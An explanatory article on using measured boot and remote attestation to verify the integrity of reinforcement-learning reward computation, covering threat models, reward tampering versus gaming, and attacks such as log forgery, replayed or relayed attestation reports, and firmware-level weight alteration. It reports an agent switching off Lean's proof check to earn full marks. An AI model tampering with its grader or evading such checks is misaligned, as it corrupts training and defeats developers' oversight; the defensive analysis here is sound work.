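# What remote attestation and measured boot can establish about the integrity of reward computation

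## How rewards are computed in training, and what their integrity means

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program called the grader gives it a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a set of tests, a rule-based checker or another neural network. Developers use this method to teach language models to write software, solve mathematical problems and operate tools. Because the model learns to produce whatever earns reward, errors in the rewards teach it the wrong behaviour.

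Measured boot and remote attestation are computer security techniques that can show a distant party what software a machine has started. In measured boot, each stage of start-up records a fingerprint of the next stage before running it. In remote attestation, the machine sends out a signed statement of those fingerprints, called an attestation report, for someone else to check. How much these techniques can establish about a reward depends on where the reward comes from and what one wants to know about it.

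### One training step

As an example, consider a small coding task whose prompt describes a bug in a calendar library, where the function that gives the number of days in a year always returns 365. The model works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run commands and edit a copy of the library. When it finishes, its output is a patch (a list of changes to the code) and a log of the commands it ran.

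Software outside the sandbox then copies the patch to a grading machine, applies it to a clean copy of the library and runs unit tests that the model has never seen. Each test calls the function with one year and compares the result with the correct answer. The same software sends the prompt, the patch and the log to a separate server that hosts a reward model, a trained neural network used as a grader. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common design as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer. In this example, the reward is 1 if every hidden test passes and the reward model's number exceeds a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise.

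Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each patch in a separate environment, then letting a separately served judge model veto a pass before the reward reaches training. The system can also be set to fail an attempt if the judge cannot be reached. The training set-up in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has separate modules for generating answers, running the reward model, applying rule-based checks such as executing code, and updating the model's weights. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), several reward functions each take in the prompt, the answer, a reference answer and the state of the attempt, and the system adds up their results with adjustable weights. In all three systems, a reward passes through several programs, and often several machines, before it has any effect. The reward path is the whole chain from the model's output, through handoff and grading, to the number the training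 update uses.

The trainer rarely uses the raw reward. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model makes several attempts at one prompt and the trainer compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The formula, as set out in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), gives attempt *i* an "advantage" of

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

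The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far a single step can move the model. Suppose the model tries the calendar task four times and only the first attempt is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If somebody changes the second reward to 1, the advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1. The update then reinforces the second attempt even though it was wrong, gives the correct attempt about two fifths less credit, and discourages the last two more strongly, although their rewards did not change.

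Changing a group's only real success to a 0 does a different kind of damage, because it makes all the rewards in the group equal. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEGO-RL*, a training framework for coding agents, that such a group contributes nothing to the update. They also observe that, since running code produces the reward, the learning signal can be no more trustworthy than the sandbox and the verifier behind it. People cannot make up for an untrustworthy sandbox or verifier by inspecting the attempts, because there are too many. Reflection's twelve production jobs processed more than 80 million.

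### Hashes, signatures and trust

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and designers aim to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. Under the widely used function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A hash used to identify code, configuration or data is called a measurement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses hashes in a set of tasks where each step depends on the one before. The grader recomputes hashes over the earlier outputs, so it rejects a forged file that has the right format but the wrong contents.

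A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the grading server signs "this patch scored 0" and somebody changes the 0 to a 1, the check fails. A successful check shows that a holder of the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true.

Every chain of checks ends at a root of trust, a component that is assumed to behave correctly because nothing else in the chain can check it. A web browser, for example, accepts a site's certificate because a second certificate verifies it. A third may verify the second, and so on until the chain reaches a certificate on a list that came with the browser. Nothing else in the chain checks that list, so it is the root of trust. In a server, the root of trust is usually circuitry or permanent code that acts before any other software.

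The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a particular security claim to hold. For the claim that the hidden tests ran unaltered, it includes the grading machine's processor, its operating system and the program that runs the tests. It does not include the text editor in the model's sandbox, because bugs there would not affect the claim. Calling these parts "trusted" means that the claim depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust.

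### Six claims about a reward

Saying that a reward "has integrity" can mean any of six things. The table lists them, using the calendar task as an example, and gives one way each claim can fail while every claim above it remains true.

| Claim | What it asserts | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded-code claim | The machine loaded the approved code and configuration. | The grading machine starts up with last month's test file, which lacks half the tests. |
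| Execution claim | That code ran unaltered and produced this output. | The right tests load, but an hour later an intruder edits the test program in memory so that failures count as passes. |
| Binding claim | The grader computed this reward from exactly these recorded inputs. | The unaltered grader gives a 1 to a different patch, and the record attaches that 1 to this one. |
| Use claim | The training update used this reward and no other in its place. | The grader gives this patch a 0 and the record is right, but the trainer receives a 1. |
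| Truthfulness claim | The recorded inputs describe what actually happened. | The log that goes to the reward model shows a test run that never took place. |
| Adequacy claim | A high score means the model did what its designers wanted. | The tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024 but not 1900, so a patch that makes every fourth year a leap year earns a 1. |

A measurement taken at start-up is evidence only about which code was loaded. It identifies a file at the moment of loading and does not change if an intruder later edits memory.

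The binding claim matters most when the grader belongs to someone else. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace that pays workers according to scores from an outside reward-model provider. The provider might swap in a cheaper model, use lower-precision arithmetic, replay an old result or return a score that belongs to another request, and the paying party could not detect any of this from the score alone. The last two are binding failures, which can happen even when the grader is genuine.

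The use claim has to cover dropped rewards. Du and colleagues give zero weight to attempts that ended in an infrastructure failure, which is sensible because the model didn't cause the sandbox to crash. But anyone who can relabel real failures as crashes could then skew the training without changing any reward. The claim also has to cover the other rewards in the group, because the advantage depends on all of them.

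Errors in the tests can also count against the model. One task in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) required the model to repair a file-upload system. The server that came with the task accepted files only in one web-form format, but the final test sent them in another. The model's solution passed three of the four tests, and the server correctly refused the malformed upload in the last one. The attempt received a 0, even though every part of the grading ran as written.

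### Who might interfere

Most work on cheating in training and evaluation considers only one adversary, the model confined to its sandbox. The model can run commands and change files there, and it can shape whatever crosses the handoff. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting such cheating in agent evaluations, defines its adversary as the agent plus any untrusted code the agent invokes. Its trusted computing base contains the evaluation host and its own recording and checking components, and it relies on the operating system and the container software to enforce the controls it reports. Trusting these components is reasonable when the adversary is a confined model, and a log kept by the host is then good evidence.

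Once a model has gained control of the host, it can edit the log, the grader, and the program that reports on the grader. Evidence then has to come from somewhere the host's operating system cannot reach.

An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's software access, controls the machine that runs the grader and usually several others. They can therefore alter the grader, the record and the trainer's copy of the reward so that all three agree. They can also restart the machine with different software. One response is to run the grader in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor shields even from the computer's own operating system.

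Someone with physical access can attack the machine at an even lower level by opening the case, attaching probes to the memory or replacing parts. How far the remaining evidence can be trusted then depends on how hard the chips are to attack.

The last party is a developer who misreports to an outsider, for example by telling a regulator that a model was trained with a safety-focused grader when a different one was used. The developer owns the machines, holds most of the keys, decides which code counts as approved and chooses which training runs to disclose. A log signed with the developer's own key therefore gives the outsider no more assurance than the developer's word. The outsider needs a signature from a key that the developer does not control, and evidence that the disclosed rewards were used to train the released model.

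The evidence to ask for therefore depends on which of these parties one distrusts. Matching hashes in a host's log may be enough to settle whether a confined model tampered with the reward computation, but of no use in a dispute with the company that runs the host.

Some failures are accidental. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in this kind of training, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped the sign of a penalty that normally keeps the model close to natural language, so the model wrote fluent text of the kind that should have scored lowest, instead of collapsing into gibberish. If such a flip occurs after the grader has returned its score, the use claim fails. If it occurs inside approved grader code, only the adequacy claim fails, and an attestation report would look normal.

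Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a more recent case, in which Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought, the model's written reasoning, to the reward function. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. For those attempts, a record listing only the final answers as inputs would have been wrong. A hash of everything the reward function received could have exposed this binding failure.

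### Tampering and weak scores

A model can get an undeserved reward by altering the process that computes the reward or by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Researchers have distinguished the two for years, though not always under the same names. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the first "reward tampering", which includes interfering with the code, the observations it uses, or the machine register that holds the reward. It calls the second "reward gaming", where the model exploits a reward function that gives high marks to the wrong behaviour. Gaming calls for a better reward function, whereas tampering may call for stronger integrity in the surrounding software and hardware, which is where attestation applies.

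*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) further divides tampering into influence on the reward function and influence on the information it receives. In the calendar task, rewriting the test program tampers with the function and breaks the loaded-code or execution claim. Faking the command log tampers with the inputs and breaks the truthfulness claim, even though the grader remains intact. The patch with the careless leap-year rule involves no tampering, and neither does finding the answer somewhere the model was not supposed to look. DeepSeek's engineers report this last problem from production in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), and conclude that checks on the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended.

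It is not always clear whether an agent tampered with the grader or exploited a flaw in it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases by whether the reward was flawed or the environment too loosely constrained, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because the two together specify the task. Zheng and colleagues describe a borderline case in which an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The agent's submission included a setting that switched off the core check, followed by an invalid proof. An isolated grader applied the submission as declared, rebuilt the project and awarded full marks. If that setting belongs to the grader's configuration, the agent tampered with the grader and the loaded-code claim is false. If it belongs to the submission, the approved grader did what its approvers had allowed, and the fault lies in what they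 approved.

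## Measured boot: how a machine records what it started

Measured boot hashes each program before it starts and stores the hash where later software cannot erase it. This is a more reliable way to check the loaded-code claim than inspecting the grading machine's files, because altered system software can display a clean copy of a file while running a different one.

### From power-on to the grader

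When a server powers on, its processor first runs code that the manufacturer has made unchangeable. This code hashes the main firmware, which prepares the hardware, and then runs it. The firmware hashes the boot loader, a small program that finds and starts the operating system. The boot loader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system. Software launched with the kernel then hashes the grader's container, which packages the grader with the files it needs. Standard firmware and boot loaders extend this chain only to the kernel, so whoever sets up the grading machine has to add the last step.

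Because the kernel is hashed before it runs, an altered kernel cannot keep its own hash out of the record. It can falsify all later entries, for example by recording the hash of the approved grader and then starting a different grader. A verifier can therefore trust the record only up to the first bad entry, and there may be no bad entry if the first code to run is bad.

Measured boot depends on three roots of trust. The root of trust for measurement takes the first hash, the root of trust for storage protects the hashes, and the root of trust for reporting signs them for outsiders. In TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to a widely used open-source firmware, the platform firmware is the root of trust for measurement and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) serves as the other two. A TPM is a security component with its own keys and a small set of protected registers, called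 platform configuration registers. It can be a separate chip or part of a larger one. On rented cloud machines it is often a program that the cloud provider runs, so the trusted computing base then includes the provider's software.

The TPM receives hashes from the firmware and other software and does not inspect the computer to check them. If corrupt firmware or other software sends a false hash, even a flawless TPM will store and sign it.

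### The extend rule

Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register, which means combining a new measurement with what is already there:

*new register = H(old register || measurement)*

Here H is a hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. The registers that record an ordinary start-up reset only when the machine restarts.

In a simplified version of the rule, the machine uses arithmetic instead of a hash function. It multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the register starts at 000, and the approved boot loader, kernel and grader have the measurements 412, 285 and 907. The boot loader changes the register to 412. The kernel changes it to 169, because 412 × 7 + 285 = 3169, and the grader changes it to 090.

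| Start-up | Measurements, in order | Register after each one |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 412, 285, 907 | 412, 169, **090** |
| Kernel altered | 412, 633, 907 | 412, 517, **526** |
| Kernel left out | 412, 907 | 412, **791** |
| Kernel and grader swapped | 412, 907, 285 | 412, 791, **822** |

Changing, dropping or reordering a stage gives a different final value. But an attacker could easily defeat arithmetic this simple. After the altered kernel has brought the register to 526, the attacker could return it to 090 by extending it once more with 408. With SHA-256, the attacker would have to find an input that hashes to one particular value out of about 10⁷⁷, which is infeasible.

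The final value does not show which stage changed, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists every measurement with a description. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024), the log captures hashes of firmware and software, firmware settings, and events critical to start-up. A verifier replays the log by starting from 000 and applying the extend rule to each entry, then compares the result with the register. An intruder who started the altered kernel could change the kernel's log entry from 633 to 285, but the replay would then give 090 while the register held 526. Because the comparison exposes such edits, the log can sit in unprotected memory.

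Real logs are much longer. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows one from an Ubuntu machine, with three informational entries followed by 136 that went into registers. A successful replay confirms the hashes but not always the descriptions beside them, because some descriptions are only labels. A verifier should therefore look up the hash itself among the reference values. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) describes this comparison, using the log and registers as evidence and a manifest for the expected values.

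Different kinds of measurement go into different registers. The table shows a common arrangement on Linux servers and, for each register, one change to the grading machine that would show up there.

| Register | Usual contents | Example of a change that would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code | Someone installs different firmware. |
| 1 | Firmware settings | Someone changes a measured hardware setting. |
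| 4 | Boot loader | The machine starts from another boot loader. |
| 7 | Secure boot policy | Someone turns off signature checks. |
| 8 | Boot loader commands and kernel options | Someone adds an option that weakens memory protection. |
| 9 | Files the boot loader reads, including the kernel | The machine loads an older kernel. |
| 10 | Files that Linux hashes as they load | The grader opens last month's test file. |
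| 17–22 | Software from a launch after power-on | The processor launches a different kernel. |

Register 8 in this table follows the practice of GRUB, a common Linux boot loader. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* explains that GRUB measures every command it executes, including those from configuration files, and the options it passes to the kernel. Other software can use the register numbers differently. Coreboot, another open-source firmware, measures code into register 2 by default and data that changes between starts into register 3, according to its *Measured Boot* documentation. Keeping changeable data out of register 2 lets a verifier calculate that register's expected value in advance.

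### Recording and blocking

Secure boot, which people often confuse with measured boot, checks the digital signature on each program before starting it and blocks the program if the signature is missing or invalid. Measured boot records each program's hash and starts the program whatever the hash is. If nobody reads the record, a machine with an altered kernel can keep producing rewards for weeks.

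Another weakness of secure boot is that a program's signature remains valid after the program goes out of date. If the grading machine's owner signs a new kernel each month, secure boot will accept an old kernel with a known security hole until somebody revokes it. With measured boot, the old kernel's hash will not match this month's reference value.

Measured boot and secure boot work well together. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EFI Platform Specification*, an older standard, added support for measuring the secure boot policy. A verifier can then see from register 7 whether signature checks were on and which keys the machine accepted. The register's value is weaker evidence than the hash of a particular kernel, but it stays the same through most software updates.

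### Starting the chain after power-on

A chain of measurements that begins at power-on is called a static chain. It includes all the firmware that runs before the kernel, and a verifier needs reference values for all of it. On a large fleet of servers from several manufacturers, keeping those values up to date takes a lot of work.

A dynamic chain, such as the one in Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), starts while the machine is already running. A boot loader or operating system executes a special instruction, and the processor resets registers 17 to 22 and measures a small module signed by the chipset manufacturer. This module measures the kernel that is about to start and checks the machine against the owner's policy, so TXT can block a launch as well as record it. The policy can list acceptable kernels and acceptable values for registers 0 to 7.

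Register 17 holds all ones after power-on, and a dynamic launch sets it to zero before the first measurement. Ordinary software cannot perform this reset. If the verifier can rebuild the register's value starting from zero, that is therefore evidence that the processor carried out the launch.

A dynamic chain is meant to remove the earlier firmware from the trusted computing base, but some of that firmware keeps running. On Intel processors, firmware in System Management Mode handles hardware events invisibly to the operating system. Rafal Wojtczuk and Joanna Rutkowska used this mode to attack Intel TXT in 2009. A dynamic launch can shorten the list of reference values for a grading machine, but the machine's owner still has to consider whether the firmware is secure.

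### Files that load after the kernel

A running kernel starts hundreds of programs, including the grader. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture continues the record at this stage. It hashes files when programs run or open them, adds the hashes to a log and extends register 10. A policy determines which files it covers.

For the calendar task, the policy should cover the program that runs the tests, the test file and, on the other server, the reward model's weights. A reward model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at 2 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds. That is acceptable once at start-up but far too slow to repeat for every reward.

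A policy can easily miss the grader. If the grader is a Python script, the machine runs the Python interpreter, which reads the script as a file. A policy limited to programs would record the interpreter, which is the same on every machine, but not the script that computes the reward.

Register 10 also has no single expected value. Many programs start at the same time, so files load in a slightly different order on each boot, which changes the register's final value. The verifier has to replay the log to confirm that it matches the register, then look up each file's hash separately. A file with an unknown hash may come from an attack or from an update that nobody added to the reference values.

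### Releasing a secret to an approved machine

A TPM can seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only when chosen registers hold chosen values. To block an altered machine without relying on a remote verifier, the grading machine's owner could encrypt the hidden tests and seal the decryption key to the approved state, 090 in the example above. If the machine starts with the altered kernel, the register holds 526 and the TPM does not release the key, so the machine cannot run the tests.

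The protection depends on which registers the key is sealed to. Sealing to register 7 alone is convenient because its value rarely changes, but the TPM will release the key to any software with an accepted signature, including the old kernel with the security hole. Sealing to registers 4, 8 and 9 ties the key to a particular boot loader, kernel and set of options, so the key becomes unavailable after each update until the owner seals it again. Owners usually keep a recovery key for this reason, and anyone who obtains it can bypass the sealing.

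After the TPM releases a key, the key is in the machine's memory, where an intruder could copy it. Start-up software can reduce the risk of a second release by extending the register with an arbitrary value as soon as it has the key, though this does not protect the copy already in memory. After the extension, the register no longer matches the value required for release, so the TPM will not release the key again until the machine restarts.

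### What escapes the record

The registers cover only what some program measured. Changing the reward model's threshold in the calendar task changes a register value if the threshold is in a measured file, but if the grader fetches it from a database at the start of each job, somebody can lower it to zero without affecting any register. The same is true of a test script that the grader downloads after start-up, unless the grader hashes the script and extends a register with the hash before running it.

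A file's measurement may not cover the whole file. The coreboot firmware, for example, hashes the contents of files in its storage but not their headers, so changing only a header does not alter the measurement. A verifier has to know which parts are left out before treating a matching hash as proof that nothing changed.

Measured boot also does not detect changes in memory, because it does not hash a program again once it is running. If a grading server has been running for two months, its registers record what it started two months ago.

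### Why firmware matters: the Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and the chip maker NVIDIA jointly demonstrated such a change from beneath the operating system (Eclypsium, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026). They set out to show that an attack on a server's infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

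Researchers altered the weights of a running model. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that they raised the probability a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and got a model to advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack can take less than a minute, and users see no sign of it. The researchers call the problem an "integrity gap" between what the machine loaded and what is producing the answers, according to *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026).

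These examples concern a chatbot's answers, but a reward model is also a set of weights in memory, so an attacker with the same access could presumably change its scores. The loaded-code claim would still be true, since the right weights loaded, but the execution claim would be false.

Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, reports that the attack works only if certain protections are off and the attacker has access to one of two extra processors in the server. These are the data processing unit, which handles network and storage traffic, and the baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can read and change the main machine's memory. According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route.

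Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells products that monitor firmware and hardware. It had also joined an NVIDIA programme for start-ups the previous December, as Eclypsium (2025) announced in a press release. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Their assessment is decent evidence that the attack works under the stated conditions, but it does not show how many data centres leave the protections off.

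Measured boot can help to establish whether a particular machine limits which devices may reach memory. Linux has options that switch off those limits, and GRUB records the options in register 8. Some of the relevant firmware settings may be recorded in register 1. A verifier could reject rewards from any machine whose record shows that the protections are off.

The extra processors are harder to deal with because they run their own firmware. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's list of what controls a running model, which includes memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices as well as software. The main machine's registers may contain nothing about the firmware on these parts. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's own security researchers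 report finding 18 vulnerabilities in management controller firmware and developing nine working exploits. A management controller can install firmware updates even when the server is off, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to replace the code that the next start-up's measurements depend on.

Some of these devices can now supply their own measurements. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several network adapters and the BlueField-3 data processing unit, which all use a hardware root of trust to provide evidence about their firmware. The owner of a grading server with such devices has to collect their measurements as well as the main machine's, and keep reference values for all of them. Otherwise somebody could replace the firmware on a data processing unit, and the server's own registers might still hold the expected values.

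## Remote attestation: how a signed report is made and checked

Measured boot stores hashes in the grading machine's registers, where the trainer cannot see them. In remote attestation, the machine's security hardware signs these hashes with its own key before they are sent to the trainer. Without the signature, altered software on the machine could send the approved hashes instead of the real ones.

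### Who does what

The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as a guide to roles and messages. It does not define a protocol that two machines could use directly.

The attester, here the grading machine, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence, and could be a service run by the developer's security team or by an outside auditor. The relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. In the calendar task this is the training process, which has to accept or refuse the grader's reward. The endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches for the attester's hardware. Someone also has to supply the reference values.

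One organisation can fill several of these roles. A developer that wants to protect its own training run from intruders can reasonably do everything except the chip maker's part. An outsider who distrusts the developer needs a separate verifier, because whoever writes the verifier's policy decides what passes. If the policy accepted any kernel, the altered machine with 526 in its register would pass just as the approved one with 090 would.

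The calendar task has two attesters, since the reward model runs on a separate server. A trainer that checks only the machine with the hidden tests has no evidence about the reward model's server, whose score can turn a pass into a 0. A single machine with several processors has a similar problem. For such composite devices, Birkholz and colleagues describe a lead attester that collects evidence from the other parts and passes it to the verifier. A server could use this method to include evidence from its data processing unit and management controller.

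### One exchange

Suppose a training job is about to start and the trainer needs to establish that the grading machine is in its approved state.

1. The verifier generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the grading machine as a challenge.
2. Software on the grading machine passes the nonce to the security hardware, which may be a TPM or part of the processor.
3. The hardware puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs the report with a private key that ordinary software cannot read.
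4. The machine sends back the report, the event log and the certificates for the signing key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates up to a key that belongs to the chip maker.
6. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, replays the log and compares the measurements with the reference values.
7. The verifier issues a result, and the trainer accepts or refuses rewards from the machine.

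The certificates usually form a short chain. The chip maker's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of the individual chip's key. The verifier already holds a copy of the root's public key, which Birkholz and colleagues call a trust anchor. Anyone who could replace that copy with their own key could certify any number of nonexistent chips.

A complete chain shows that a genuine chip signed the report, but not who owns the chip or where it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that would not want to let every healthy laptop from one manufacturer onto its network. A trainer that accepts any genuine chip has the same problem, because an intruder can buy or rent one. The verifier can instead store the keys of particular grading machines and accept only those. For a large fleet, the owner can act as a second endorser and vouch only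 for its own machines.

### Two routes for the result

In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the grading machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to the trainer. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the trainer, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

The passport model suits a large training run. A grading machine can show one result to many trainers, and each trainer needs only the verifier's public key to check it, even if the graders run on chips from several manufacturers. However, results go out of date. If a result lasts 24 hours and the security team withdraws approval of a kernel at noon, a machine with that kernel can keep using its morning result until the next morning. A background check applies the current policy every time, but it adds a delay and fails whenever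 the verifier is unreachable.

The background check also gives an outside auditor evidence signed by the chip itself, which the auditor can take to any verifier. A passport from the developer's verifier is only as reliable as the developer's policy. Developers may be reluctant to hand over the raw evidence because it can reveal that a machine runs weak firmware, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers could use such information to choose targets.

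### What a report contains

The exact format depends on the manufacturer. The table lists the main fields in reports from processors with a trusted execution environment. A TPM's report is simpler and consists mostly of register values and the nonce.

| Field | Contents | What can go wrong if the verifier ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Hash of the protected software's initial contents | A program that gives every patch a 1 passes, as long as it runs on a genuine chip. |
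| Run-time registers | Hashes of what that software loaded later | The approved system starts, then loads last month's test file. |
| Firmware version | Version of the processor's security firmware | A machine passes with old firmware that has a known security hole. |
| Debug flag | Whether the host may inspect and change protected memory | An administrator edits the score in memory while every measurement stays correct. |
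| Caller data | A free field that the protected software fills in | An intruder uses a report from another occasion or another connection. |

Not every processor offers all five. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are two common technologies for protecting whole virtual machines. TDX has four run-time registers, but SEV-SNP has none, so SEV-SNP operators who need them usually add a software TPM.

The debug flag exists because programmers need to look inside protected software while developing it. Debug mode is also useful to attackers, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device, described in *DDRop*, that can force a protected virtual machine on Intel TDX into debug mode.

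The caller data field holds up to 64 bytes on both Intel and AMD. The software can put a nonce there, or a hash of the nonce combined with a public key or some other value. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that AMD's firmware signs the field without interpreting it. A valid signature on a public key therefore doesn't show that the machine generated the key well or that nobody else has the matching private key.

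Verifiers sometimes get these checks wrong. Sardar and colleagues list an August 2026 advisory disclosing that the verifier in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in protected virtual machines, could accept AMD reports with empty or missing caller data. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. In the same month, Edgeless Systems disclosed that policies generated by its product Contrast missed some substituted container images. On a grading machine, a flaw like that could let somebody swap the tests without causing the check to fail.

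### Freshness and replay

Without a nonce, an intruder could save a report while the grading machine was in its approved state, restart the machine with the altered kernel, and send the saved report whenever the verifier requested one. The nonce prevents this replay attack because the old report contains the wrong number, and the intruder cannot change the number without invalidating the signature.

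A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may come from a start-up months earlier. The machine's state can also change just after it signs. In a ten-day training job with a single challenge at the start, the machine could restart on day three with different software, and the trainer would not find out without a new check. Birkholz and colleagues accept that some gap is unavoidable and let the verifier or relying party decide how old a report may be.

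A signed timestamp or an epoch identifier can replace the nonce. A timestamp removes the need for a challenge, but many trusted execution environments have no trustworthy clock. An epoch identifier is a value that a central service sends to every machine at regular intervals. With 1,000 grading machines and hourly checks, a verifier would have to create and track 24,000 nonces a day, whereas the service could issue just 24 identifiers. However, an attacker could replay a report until its identifier expires. A report from 10:05 would remain usable until 11:00, or until noon if the verifier also accepts the previous identifier to allow for network delays.

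### What a valid report supports

If every check succeeds, the verifier can conclude that a key certified by this manufacturer signed these measurements after this challenge. The loaded-code claim needs several further assumptions:

- Only genuine hardware can use the signing key. An attacker with a copy of the key could forge a report with any measurements.
- The hardware and the first code to run recorded the measurements correctly.
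- The measurements cover everything that affects the score.
- The reference values belong to the code that somebody approved.
- The machine has not restarted with other software since it signed.
- The report describes the machine that is sending the rewards.

The last assumption is easy to overlook because a trainer normally receives the report and the rewards over the same connection. Researchers showed in 2026 that using the same connection does not guarantee that the assumption holds.

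### Tying the report to the connection

A trainer would normally fetch rewards over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. The two sides then encrypt everything they send. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, and many designs send it during the handshake.

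*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a diversion attack on such designs. Two of the protocols, one from Intel and one that an IETF group proposed, send the report in place of the usual certificate, so the client checks the server's software but not its identity. An attacker can redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a trusted execution environment. The danger to a trainer is that the attacker may have broken into that server, perhaps after taking it apart. If the server still graded patches properly, the diversion would do little harm. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly argues that, under its assumptions, diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack.

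In a relay attack, the report comes from the right machine but the connection ends at the attacker's. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examis seven choices of caller data meant to prevent this. It models the protocols in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, and reports relay attacks on all seven. Four of the choices are single values: the client's random number from the handshake, a separate nonce for attestation, the server's public key, and the "early exporter", a value computed from the client's opening message. The other three combine some of these.

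If the field holds only a nonce, an intruder who gets the trainer to connect to the intruder's machine can relay a valid report from the real grading machine. The trainer sends its nonce, the intruder forwards it to the real machine, and the intruder passes the resulting report back to the trainer. The certificate chain, the nonce and the register value of 090 are all correct. The trainer then sends its patches to the intruder's machine, which can return a reward of 1 for each. The loaded-code claim is true of the real grading machine, but that machine did not compute any of the rewards.

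Including the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the intruder also needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, concerns this version of the attack. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the vulnerability affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, and an attacker must first extract the private key through physical access, a side channel (such as a leak through timing or power use) or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time.

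How much this matters depends on how likely the key is to leak. *TEE Anchor* holds that, under its assumptions, a leak requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues think faulty software or weak random numbers could also cause one, and mention AMD processors that could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They do not show that this exposed a key in any attested TLS product. At a meeting in March 2026, recorded in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm asked why the analysis considered only a leak of that key. Sardar replied that this is the case in which the attack works, and that a key could leak briefly or while somebody was loading it onto the machine.

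The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with scores of 5.9 or less for several hardware attacks and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field. Their claim seems somewhat overstated, since two of the hardware attacks on their list have no score and the attack on Cocos AI starts with a stolen key. Still, a trainer that rents grading from an outside provider should take the flaw seriously, because the provider has physical access to the machines. A model confined to its sandbox is much less of a concern, because it should have no way to intercept traffic between the trainer and the grader.

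### Repairs and the standards group

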